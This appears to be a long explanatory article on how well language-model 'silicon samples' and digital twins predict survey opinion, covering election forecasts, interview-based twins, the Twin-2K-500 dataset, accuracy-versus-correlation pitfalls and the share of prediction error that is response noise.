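Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if they shared a bias. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were about equally accurate. Averaging GPT's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude left the overall error essentially unchanged, so the two models probably make many of the same mistakes.

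Extra information had mixed effects. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* added voting records and a question about support for Trump's tariffs, and used a newer model, GPT-5. The fullest version improved the generic ballot estimate but worsened the estimate of Trump's approval. In the June test, adding current news and an estimate of national opinion to the prompt made the estimates worse on most questions. The model treated the national estimate as an instruction for each persona, so the simulated people became more alike.

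Two changes did help. Having the model reason step by step about each persona cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The second change adjusted the answers afterward. Morris and colleagues separately asked the model what share of the whole population would choose each option, then shifted every persona's log-odds by the same amount until the overall result was halfway between the original result and that national estimate.

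The correction can bring a total closer to the truth without adding information about individuals. In an invented example, two equally common kinds of persona have an 80% and a 40% chance of saying yes, for a total of 60%. If the national estimate is 40%, the target is 50%, and the correction shifts the two probabilities to about 71% and 29%. The total falls by ten points, but the first kind of persona is still more likely to say yes.

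Morris and colleagues also tried to separate the sources of the 6.6-point error. The predicted party, ideology and other political traits missed their real distributions by about 3.6 points, and they attribute the remaining 3.0 points to the language model. Simple subtraction can't reliably separate the two, because an error in the share of Democrats doesn't produce an equal error on DC statehood, and two sources of error can partly cancel. Still, it seems safe to say that better personas alone would not have fixed the problem.

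### Fourteen Senate races

A model tested on old polls may reproduce results from its training data. To rule this out, Verasight generated its forecasts for 14 of the 2026 Senate races five weeks before the election and did not revise them. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a model of the electorate calibrated to the 2024 election result and Pew's national party identification figures. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, supplied the vote probabilities.

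| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Ordinary polls did badly too, and a difference of one correctly called winner out of 14 is small. A shared lean explains much of the difference in error. The squared typical error equals the squared lean plus the variance around it, so removing the lean leaves a typical error of about 6.0 points for the synthetic polls and 5.2 for the real ones. The synthetic polls were therefore nearly as good at distinguishing the states but worse at estimating the overall level. Calibrating the personas to 2024, a year that Trump won, may have contributed to this if voters had since moved away from his party.

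The synthetic voters also got the direction of most demographic divides right, and their subgroup figures correlated at 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll. But the simulated divides were too small, an error that doesn't lower a correlation. The largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose past vote or party gives a simulator little information.

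### Do models exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reported that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. In Verasight's June test, by contrast, the simulated Republicans were not far enough to the right and the simulated Democrats not far enough to the left, so both groups' answers were too close to an even split. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample.

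Both organisations run surveys of real people, so they have an interest in finding errors in synthetic ones. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) states that Pew does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026), also published by Pew, counts synthetic surveys among the difficulties facing pollsters. This interest would be a reason to doubt the two organisations' results if only they had found large errors, but academic studies have found large errors too. It also can't explain why the two disagree about the direction of the errors, since errors in either direction would count against their competitors.

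The way Verasight assigned political traits offers a better explanation. Pew tested digital twins with detailed profiles, while Verasight's June personas had a party and a past vote that separate statistical models had predicted from demographics and location. Suppose 100 people have the same age, race, education and home town. Fifty are Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and fifty are Republicans who voted for Trump. If a program assigns party and vote separately, each at the correct rate of 50%, the totals will still be right, but about half of the simulated Democrats will receive a Trump vote. A language model that based its answers on these profiles would make Democrats and Republicans look too similar.

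Verasight's other June results fit this account. The model did not make Black voters, young people or college graduates look too evenly divided, although all three groups lean Democratic. Their race, age and education came directly from the census, so they had not been scrambled in the same way. And when Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT each respondent's real party, it overstated the hostility between the parties. Simulated Democrats were warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats, with errors of 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale.

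The way a model gives its answers could have a similar effect. In the June test, each persona's answer was a set of probabilities, and averaging these preserves the model's uncertainty. If every persona instead gives only its most likely answer, the results resemble those of the majority rule in the transport example and show both patterns that Chapekis and colleagues described.

But neither explanation fully accounts for the Senate forecasts, in which even the demographic divides were too small. The subject of the question and the choice of model also seem to matter. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health to values. The models understated group differences in lived experience, such as access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race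 on other questions. Sometimes different models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Pew and Verasight could therefore both be right about their own tests, and no single correction, such as widening all the gaps by a fixed amount, would fix silicon samples in general.

Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the survey average comes from real answers that they didn't have access to. A model could predict every difference between groups correctly and still be less accurate if its overall average was wrong. Even so, this evidence suggests that someone who already has a national figure would often estimate a group's opinions more accurately by using that figure than by using a model's answers. Accuracy was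 lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some of these groups are hard to reach with surveys, so a substitute would be most valuable for them.

Researchers can also check whether a simulation's results are consistent across levels of aggregation. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, by Li, Li and Qiu (2025), reports inconsistencies of this kind in tests of GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The questions came from the 2020 American National Election Studies and covered only abortion and unauthorised immigration, but these are among the most familiar issues in American politics, so one would expect the models to do well on them.

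### Where the evidence stops short of individuals

Most of these tests could not have measured how accurately a model predicts individuals. The people in Verasight's June test came from census records. Nobody had asked them about Trump or Venezuela, so there were no real answers to compare with the simulated ones. Morris and colleagues call them digital twins, although none corresponded to a survey respondent. The Senate personas came from a model of the electorate, and the only real outcome to compare them with was each state's vote total. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with groups, so they had no individual predictions to check.

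Verasight's first study based each persona on a real respondent, and it shows that a fairly accurate total can hide many individual errors. The model's estimate of Trump's approval was about four points off, but it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of him as approving. If 55% of the public disapproved, for example, those errors alone would add 11 points to his estimated approval. Errors in the other direction must have cancelled much of this for the total to be only four points off. The totals don't show whether such errors are random or follow a pattern, or whether the model would do better with a longer record of each person.

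## Studies that check predictions against the same person's answers

A paired study compares each prediction with the answer of the person whose record the model was given. The researcher collects a long record from every participant, puts part of it in the prompt and keeps the rest to check the predictions. The held-back questions must not be too similar to anything in the prompt, or the model can copy answers instead of predicting them. Some studies also ask participants the held-back questions a second time to measure how closely they reproduce their own answers. This test-retest reliability serves as a benchmark for the model.

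### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults using long spoken interviews. An AI interviewer asked each person 99 scripted questions about their life, work, family and views, and about 82 follow-up questions of its own. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

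The researchers put the whole transcript in the prompt and had a model predict the person's survey answers. A prediction counted as right only if it matched exactly. They then divided the model's score by the person's own consistency:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the model got right}}{\text{share of answers the person repeated two weeks later}}$$

Suppose someone answers 100 questions twice and gives the same answer to 80 of them, and the model gets 68 of the 100 right. The normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%, although the model was wrong about 32 answers. In the original 2024 results, simulations based on interviews averaged about 85% on this measure and those based only on demographic facts about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

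Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and now emphasise the raw scores. The table gives their results on 150 survey questions, after they removed 27 that overlapped with the interview. The last column shows each average divided by the participants' average consistency.

| Prediction | Exact matches | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
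| Most common answer, given to everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that gives everyone the same answers scores 75% on the scale the project is known for, so most of an 85% score requires no knowledge of the person. Demographic facts add almost nothing. Interview and survey answers together raise the share of exact matches by 13.5 points compared with always predicting the most common answer, which is about two thirds of the gain needed to match the participants' own consistency.

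Some of this gain comes from finding answers in the transcript, and some from inferring them. In their interviews, participants state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The gain also depends on what the model has to predict. On the personality test, the model with both sources had an average error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.65 for giving everyone the sample average. In the economic games, the interviews didn't help. Every version of the simulation had an average error of 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so their choices had a stable component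 to predict.

Three of the researchers, including Park, later cofounded Simile, the startup that sells AI twins. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards. They have published their code but not the interviews, which would be hard to anonymise.

### Twin-2K-500

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making and testing digital twins. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions in early 2025, in online sessions that took about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. Participants also took part in 16 judgement and decision-making experiments, most of them classics, and said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price.

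The researchers held back the experiments and the buying decisions, 88 questions in all, and put everything else in the twin's prompt. The last session repeated the held-back questions. Unlike Park and colleagues, they based accuracy on absolute error, which gives partial credit for near misses. They averaged the scores within each of 17 tasks and then across tasks.

The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% benchmark set by people repeating their own answers. But random guessing was 59.2% accurate, which is 72% of the benchmark. The study did not test personas with only demographic facts, or a rule that gives everyone the same answer, so it can't show how much of the twins' accuracy came from the hundreds of answers in their prompts.

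Some of the experiments suggest that the twins made little use of those answers. One question concerned a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it but prevents a flu with a 10% death rate. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. When choosing between two lotteries, the human participants were split, but every twin took the safer one. When asked to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54.

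### The same twins on 164 new outcomes

For a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article, apply for a job or accept an algorithm's hiring decision. Many of the questions were new, so the model's training data was less likely to include them or published results about them. The researchers registered their outcomes and basic scores in advance.

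Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers in its prompt. The researchers compared the twins with personas based on only 14 demographic facts, and with an "empty persona" that contained nothing about the person.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Empty persona | 73.4% | 0.08 |
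| Demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |

By accuracy, the full record was worth 1.4 points over knowing nothing about the person, and its lead over the demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. It did improve the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to only 4% of the variance in people's answers. (The empty persona's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers differed between versions.)

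The digital twins' group averages weren't very close either, even though each twin was based on hundreds of answers. The twins' mean answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human mean, and the difference was statistically significant for 64% of the outcomes.

### How accuracy and correlation come apart

One outcome in the 19 studies was a rating of how little control people felt they had. Giving the model the full record instead of demographic facts raised the correlation for this outcome from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

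In an invented example, six people rate their worry about online tracking from 1 to 7, and three models predict their ratings.

| | Fay | Gus | Hana | Ivo | Jun | Kim | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 89% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 89% | undefined |
| Model 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 1 |

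Model 1 has an accuracy of 89% and reproduces the distribution of ratings exactly, but its predictions contain no information about who is more worried. Everyone's real rating is within one point of 5, so any prediction near 5 scores well on a seven-point scale. Model 2 gets the same 89% without using anyone's record. Model 3 ranks all six people perfectly, but its predictions are two points too low, so its accuracy is about what random guessing would get.

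Model 3 would be the best choice for a company that wants to contact its most worried customers, but none of the models can reliably predict whether Fay would answer 4 or 6. Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that their twins are somewhat useful for sorting people but hardly better than the empty persona at predicting a particular person's answer.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues name five ways in which the twins misrepresented people:

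- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the empty persona's answers than to those of the real people, with average gaps of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins were closer still to the personas with only demographic facts, with an average gap of 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering as an average woman instead of an individual one.
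- **Representation bias.** Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias.** The twins had more faith in other people than their human counterparts did, and were more comfortable with technology such as algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins knew too much and reasoned too well. They also failed to show some common human biases, unless the experiment was a well-known one that the model had probably read about.

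The evidence for the first two is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect use of limited information would produce similar gaps. In the transport example, the best possible predictions from where people live are 0.8 in the cities and 0.4 in the countryside. These are closer to a generic answer than to the real people, since they are 0.2 away from the national rate of 0.6 but on average 0.4 away from people's actual answers. The gaps show that the twins are poor copies of individuals, but not that the model ignored information it could have used.

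With more informative records, the pattern can reverse. Park and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 of their participants. Simulations based on demographic facts matched a generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time.

### Which people and topics the twins predicted better

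The higher accuracy for political moderates may partly result from how accuracy is measured. If the twins' predictions cluster near the middle of the scale, they will be more accurate for people whose answers are also near the middle, even if the model has learned nothing specific about those people.

The gap in accuracy between education groups may also have more than one cause. On the General Social Survey, simulations based on demographic facts were 6.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted education group than for the worst. Adding the interview and survey answers cut this gap to 2.7 points. The participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so some people may be harder to predict because their answers are less stable.

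The twins' answers correlated more strongly with people's answers on questions about reasoning ability, dealings with technology, and some social subjects, such as conflict, helping others and personality. The correlations were lower when one answer was clearly more socially acceptable than another, which fits the twins' tendency to give the respectable answer. They were also lower for politics, although Verasight's simulations did best on presidential approval and voting intentions, which depend heavily on party. The political questions in the 19 studies were often less familiar, such as what people think of someone who donates to both parties.

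### Comparisons with ordinary statistical methods

The twins' low correlations could mean that the model used the records badly, or that the records contained little relevant to the new questions. To find out, Peng and colleagues gave the same records to XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. Unlike the twins, XGBoost was trained on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 participants in the training data, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants, and companies are interested in them because they could save the expense of surveying that many people.

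This suggests that the records themselves are a large part of the problem. Someone's personality scores and attitude to risk may not reveal much about which articles they would share. But 650 people is a small training set for a method that has hundreds of earlier answers to choose from, so 0.29 isn't a firm upper limit on how well the records can predict sharing.

On the General Social Survey, decision trees and the language model were again similarly accurate. Trees trained on other participants' answers matched 72.6% of answers, compared with 72.8% for Claude with the interview and survey answers. The trees had the advantage of learning from answers to the same questions they were predicting, but only Claude had the interviews.

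*Simulating Public Opinion* compares the language model Gemma with random forests on election survey data, and with a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone. In the first experiment, Gemma received only three facts about each respondent, which it had picked as the most useful for the question. Gemma had an F1 score of 0.59 on the climate change question, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. The gap was smaller on same-sex marriage (0.68 compared with 0.59), and on drug addiction the baseline did slightly better than Gemma.

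When Gemma received people's political attitudes and moral values, its score on climate change rose to 0.70. Answers to many election survey questions are correlated in this way, so a few political answers can reveal a lot about the others. On gun regulation, however, the forest's best score was still 0.08 higher than Gemma's.

### Easy questions and typical people

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested digital personas on a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same people for years. They built the personas from background facts and answers given before 2023, then predicted later answers. For each of two sets of questions, they sampled 500 people. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 gave these results:

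| What GPT-5.4 knew | Exact matches | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.53 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Background, a summary of past answers and the most relevant past answers | 53.1% | 0.31 |

The last column shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell by more than 40%, while exact matches rose by only about 5 points. Personas make the model's answers more varied, which brings their distribution closer to the human one even when the model assigns many of the less common answers to the wrong people.

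Exact matches were most frequent on questions with few options, on questions where most people agreed, and for people whose answers resembled everyone else's. Jia and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when a persona would be right, and the most useful predictor was how much the human answers varied.

Predicting a person's answer requires the least knowledge about them when most people answer the question the same way. Always giving the majority answer works well on such questions and fails only for the unusual people a digital twin would be most useful for identifying.

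The simulated distributions were closest to the human ones on family, politics and religion, and furthest from them on social integration, leisure and personality. Simulation worked well for politics here but badly in the 19 new studies, perhaps because the Dutch panel asks about lasting views that earlier answers can reveal. The Dutch result is also about distributions, while the result from the 19 studies is about individuals.

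### Why 88% and 0.2 can describe the same twins

Scores of 85% and 88% relative to people's own consistency seem much better than a correlation of 0.2, but the 88% and the 0.2 come from twins of the same people, built in much the same way. The twins' accuracy was slightly higher in the new studies (74.8%) than in the original test (71.7%). Unlike the original test, the new studies also reported the accuracy a model could reach without any information about the person, which was 73.4%.

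Some correlations are misleading in the same way. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between people's personality traits and simulations based on demographic facts, but they calculated it across the five traits within each person and then averaged over people. Like a correlation pooled over many survey items, it can be high just because most people score higher on some traits than on others. In the Twin-2K-500 data, for example, the average score out of 5 is 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. The simulations' average error was no smaller than the error from predicting the sample average, which confirms that the 0.73 reflected little information about individuals.

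Scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. Information about the person added 13.5 points on the General Social Survey and 1.4 points in the 19 new studies. The survey asks about settled facts and long-held attitudes, and the model had access to the person's answers to related questions. The new studies often asked for reactions to something the person had never seen. But the two projects also used different models, records and scoring rules, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed.

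Random guessing is too weak a baseline, since any model that predicts popular answers will beat it. An empty persona is a better test of what the record adds, but it can be wrong about the population, so a twin may score higher by correcting the average without capturing anything specific to the individual. The most common human answer, or the item mean for answers on a scale, is a stricter baseline because it comes from the population's real answers. Dahiya reports 77.5% accuracy for his company's simulated audience and calls it state of the art. The twins scored 74.8%, but on different questions, so the two scores can't be ranked without a baseline for each.

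## Repeated answers and the share of the miss that is noise

When a model mispredicts someone's answer, it may have missed a stable view, or the person might have answered differently on another day. A better model could fix only the first kind of error. Researchers can estimate how much each contributes by asking the same people the same questions again.

### Why people change their answers

In 1980, the American National Election Studies interviewed the same people in January and June, asking questions including whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut services to save money. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, grouped the answers into four categories, including "unsure", and found that only about half of people gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so by chance.

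The political scientist Philip Converse had proposed an explanation in 1964. He argued that many people have no opinion on an issue and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. His data came from Americans interviewed three times over four years. People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If opinions had been shifting gradually, the second answers should have been the better predictor. On one question, about the role of government in areas such as housing and electricity, the data almost perfectly fitted a population in which some people never change their minds and everyone else answers as if flipping a coin. If Converse was right, no model could predict the second group's answers better than chance, however much information it had about them.

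Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have stable attitudes but have difficulty translating them into the vague wording of survey questions. They called the resulting variation measurement error. Zaller and Feldman objected that this error makes up at least half the variance of typical attitude items, and that nobody had explained what it consists of.

In their own account, people hold many "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and these often conflict. A question brings a few of them to mind, especially those the person has thought about recently, and the answer is their average. One teacher they interviewed in May strongly favoured more government services because schools needed the money. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools.

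When interviewers had people talk through an issue before answering, about three quarters expressed some conflict or ambivalence. In another version of the survey, people explained their answers afterwards. Those whose explanations all supported the same side in both interviews repeated their answers 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those whose explanations were evenly split repeated their answers only 50% to 59% of the time, though this group had at most 11 people per issue. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because people may have found reasons to justify an answer they had already given.

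The accounts also differ over who should be inconsistent. Zaller and Feldman cite evidence that people who know more about politics give more stable answers, as both they and Converse would expect. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that people with weaker party ties were no less consistent than strong partisans. This is some evidence against the idea that people who pay little attention to politics answer at random, although party ties are only a rough guide to how closely someone follows politics.

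Zaller and Feldman's theory implies that how often people repeat their own answers is a useful benchmark for a model, but not the highest score it could reach. Suppose 80% of someone's considerations favour more government services, and each time they're asked, one consideration comes to mind at random and determines the answer. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But a model with perfect information about this person's considerations would always predict "more services" and be right 80% of the time.

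The order of questions also affects which considerations come to mind. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Unlike one teacher's change of mind, this shift doesn't average out over a large sample, so the human figures that a silicon sample has to match depend partly on the questionnaire.

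### Splitting an answer into signal and noise

Even without knowing what makes answers unstable, researchers can estimate how much of the variation between people lasts. Ahn and colleagues did this with the Twin-2K-500 data, in which 2,057 people answered 49 items twice, typically about four weeks apart. They converted all the answers to a 0-to-100 scale and split them three times.

The first split is between the item mean and the person's deviation from it. The second divides that deviation into a stable signal, which recurs when the person answers again, and noise, which doesn't. The third divides the stable signal into a person signal and a person-by-item signal. The person signal is someone's general tendency to answer above or below average, whatever the item. The person-by-item signal is the remainder, which reflects the person's stable views on particular items.

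Here is an invented example, in which Rosa answers three items twice:

| | Spend more on public transport | Most people can be trusted | Worried about online tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Rosa's first answer | 95 | 40 | 60 |
| Rosa's second answer | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| Average deviation (stable signal) | +30 | 0 | −15 |
| Person signal | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Person-by-item signal | +25 | −5 | −20 |
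| Noise in the first answer | +5 | −10 | +5 |

Rosa's person signal is +5, the average of her stable deviations. Her first answer on transport is the item mean of 60, plus 5 because she tends to give high answers, plus 25 because she particularly favours transport spending, plus 5 that is gone when she answers again.

In reality, two answers are too few to pin down anyone's stable views, because their average still contains some noise. But they are enough to estimate how much of the variation across thousands of people is stable. If the noise in people's first answers is unrelated to the noise in their second, any correlation between the two sets of deviations has to come from the stable signal. That correlation was 0.612, so the stable signal makes up 61.2% of the variance in deviations:

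| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

People answer quite inconsistently, but most of the difference between them on an item persists four weeks later. Nearly nine tenths of that stable difference is specific to particular items rather than due to a general tendency to answer high or low. Inferring that Rosa tends to give high answers therefore does little to help a model predict her responses unless it can also infer that she cares about transport and isn't worried about tracking.

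Noise here means any change in a person's answers within the four weeks, including real changes of mind. People may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make their views look more stable than they are.

De-meaned R² measures how much of the variance in deviations a model explains. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to item $i$, $\hat{z}_{pi}$ is the model's prediction and $\bar{z}_i$ is the average human answer, then

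$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \text{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i,\; \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i\right)$$

with the correlation taken over all pairs of people and items at once. A perfect predictor of the stable signal would score 61.2% on the Twin-2K-500 items. Using people's earlier answers as the predictions would score only about 37% (0.612 squared), because those answers contain noise of their own.

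The measure needs answers that can be placed on a scale, so Ahn and colleagues left out items with unordered options, such as a choice between brands. That removed more than half of the 126 Twin-2K-500 items. In a rougher analysis that kept all 126, the model's score rose only from 5.3% to 6.2%.

### What the models recovered

Ahn and colleagues scored existing predictions from Twin-2K-500, from the new studies that Peng and colleagues ran with the same participants, and from Argyle's original work on the American National Election Studies. They also used SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science studies with over 400,000 participants. Its developers had trained a model called Socrates on 170 of these studies, and Ahn and colleagues tested it on the other 40.

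| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election studies | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The item-mean baseline, which gives everyone the average answer of other participants, was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. (The datasets define accuracy differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.)

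The comparison with the baseline shows that a model could reach these accuracies without knowing anything about the individuals. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their study on the grounds that they have an unfair advantage, because they use real answers to the question the model has to predict. This is a good objection to treating the baseline as a practical alternative to a model, since a company with a new question has no human average to use.

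The models' predictions contained some information about individuals but still lost, partly because their averages were off. In the new studies, GPT-4.1's average prediction for an item typically missed the human average by 8.6 points out of 100, and its predictions captured too little about individuals to make up for this. The individual information was real, however, since GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² fell almost to zero when each person was matched with someone else's predictions in the reassignment test described earlier.

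These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the miss is noise. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3% of the variance in people's deviations. Of the 94.7% it left unexplained, noise accounts for 38.8 points, or about two fifths, and the rest is stable signal that the model failed to capture.

Ahn and colleagues also estimated how much of each kind of signal one could predict from people's earlier answers and from the model's predictions:

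| Predictor | Person-by-item signal recovered | Person signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier answer to the same item | 58% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 32% |

The model wasn't given these earlier answers, so it is unreasonable to expect it to match them. They show that the signal exists and that one noisy answer is enough to recover more than half of it. But most uses of a digital twin involve questions the person has never been asked.

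Only Twin-2K-500 contains repeated answers, so Ahn and colleagues assumed the same stable share for the new studies. Under that assumption, GPT-4.1 recovered about 9% of the person-by-item signal in the new studies. People's reactions to unfamiliar situations may well be less stable than their answers to the Twin-2K-500 items. But even if the retest correlation were 0.40 instead of 0.61, the model would still have recovered only about 16%.

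### Policy opinions are easier

The 10% is an average, and the share varies widely between kinds of question. In one Twin-2K-500 task, participants said how much they supported each of ten policies, then estimated what percentage of the public supported it. The table gives the person-by-item signal for each set of items as a percentage of the variance in deviations.

| Items | Signal available | Recovered by earlier answers | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini |
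|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 items | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the signal on people's own policy views, but less than a hundredth on the other 29 items, many of which came from judgement experiments. Half of the variance in deviations was stable and particular to the item, so the answers to those 29 items weren't mostly noise.

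This is probably because the records contain more information about a person's politics than about how they react to a judgement puzzle. Someone's party and ideology are good clues to whether they support a particular policy. Ideology and party identification are also closely related to each other and to other political facts. Consistent with this, GPT-3's predictions in the election studies explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

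The low score for estimated public support is harder to interpret because people gave these estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 but gave their own views on a five-point scale. The model may be bad at predicting what people think others support, or it may have had trouble with the finer scale.

### How the same twins passed one test and failed another

The Twin-2K-500 project reported that its twins were nearly 90% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, but Peng and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 in the new studies. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original accuracy test and added the comparison it lacked:

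| Prediction | Accuracy | Relative to people's own repeat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 72.7% | 89.0% |
| Item mean | 75.6% | 92.6% |
| The person's own repeat answer | 81.6% | 100% |

On the original measure, predicting the item mean for every participant scores higher than using each participant's own digital twin. The item mean scores only 6 points below people's own repeat answers, so knowledge of the individual can raise the score only a little.

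Peng and colleagues' test uses a correlation across people, which measures only how well predictions tell people apart. Predicting the item mean for everyone does not improve the score, so both results can be correct.

### Richer personas, other models and a simple regression

Peng and colleagues had released predictions made with 23 combinations of model, persona and settings, which allowed Ahn and colleagues to test whether more information about a person helps. These are the results for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero:

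| Persona | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.1% |
| Demographic facts | 2.2% |
| Summary of the person's psychological traits | 2.5% |
| Full record | 4.4% |

The full record scored twice as high as the demographic facts alone, so richer personas clearly helped, but the gains were small compared with what was left to explain. The summary recovered slightly less person-by-item signal than the demographic facts. Its small advantage over them came from the person signal, perhaps because a summary of traits describes someone's general tendencies better than their view of a particular question.

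Randomness in the model's replies also mattered. GPT-4.1's score fell from 4.4% to 3.1% when it had the same full record but ran at the default temperature. At that setting, the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.2% and 2.8%, and DeepSeek scored 3.4%. The newer models were not clearly better, but all of these models are now at least a generation old. Park and colleagues' simulations with the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on General Social Survey questions than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, at least when the model had interviews or related survey answers.

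Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome from many variables at once, to the records. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the new studies, two to three times as much as the language models did, so the records contain information that the models failed to turn into correct predictions.

However, the regression, like the decision trees that Peng and colleagues tested, had learned from other participants' answers to the same items. Ahn and colleagues therefore conclude that they can't tell from their results whether information is missing from the records or the language models fail to use it. Both probably contribute, since even the regression captured only about a quarter of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500, though a more flexible method might find more in the same records.

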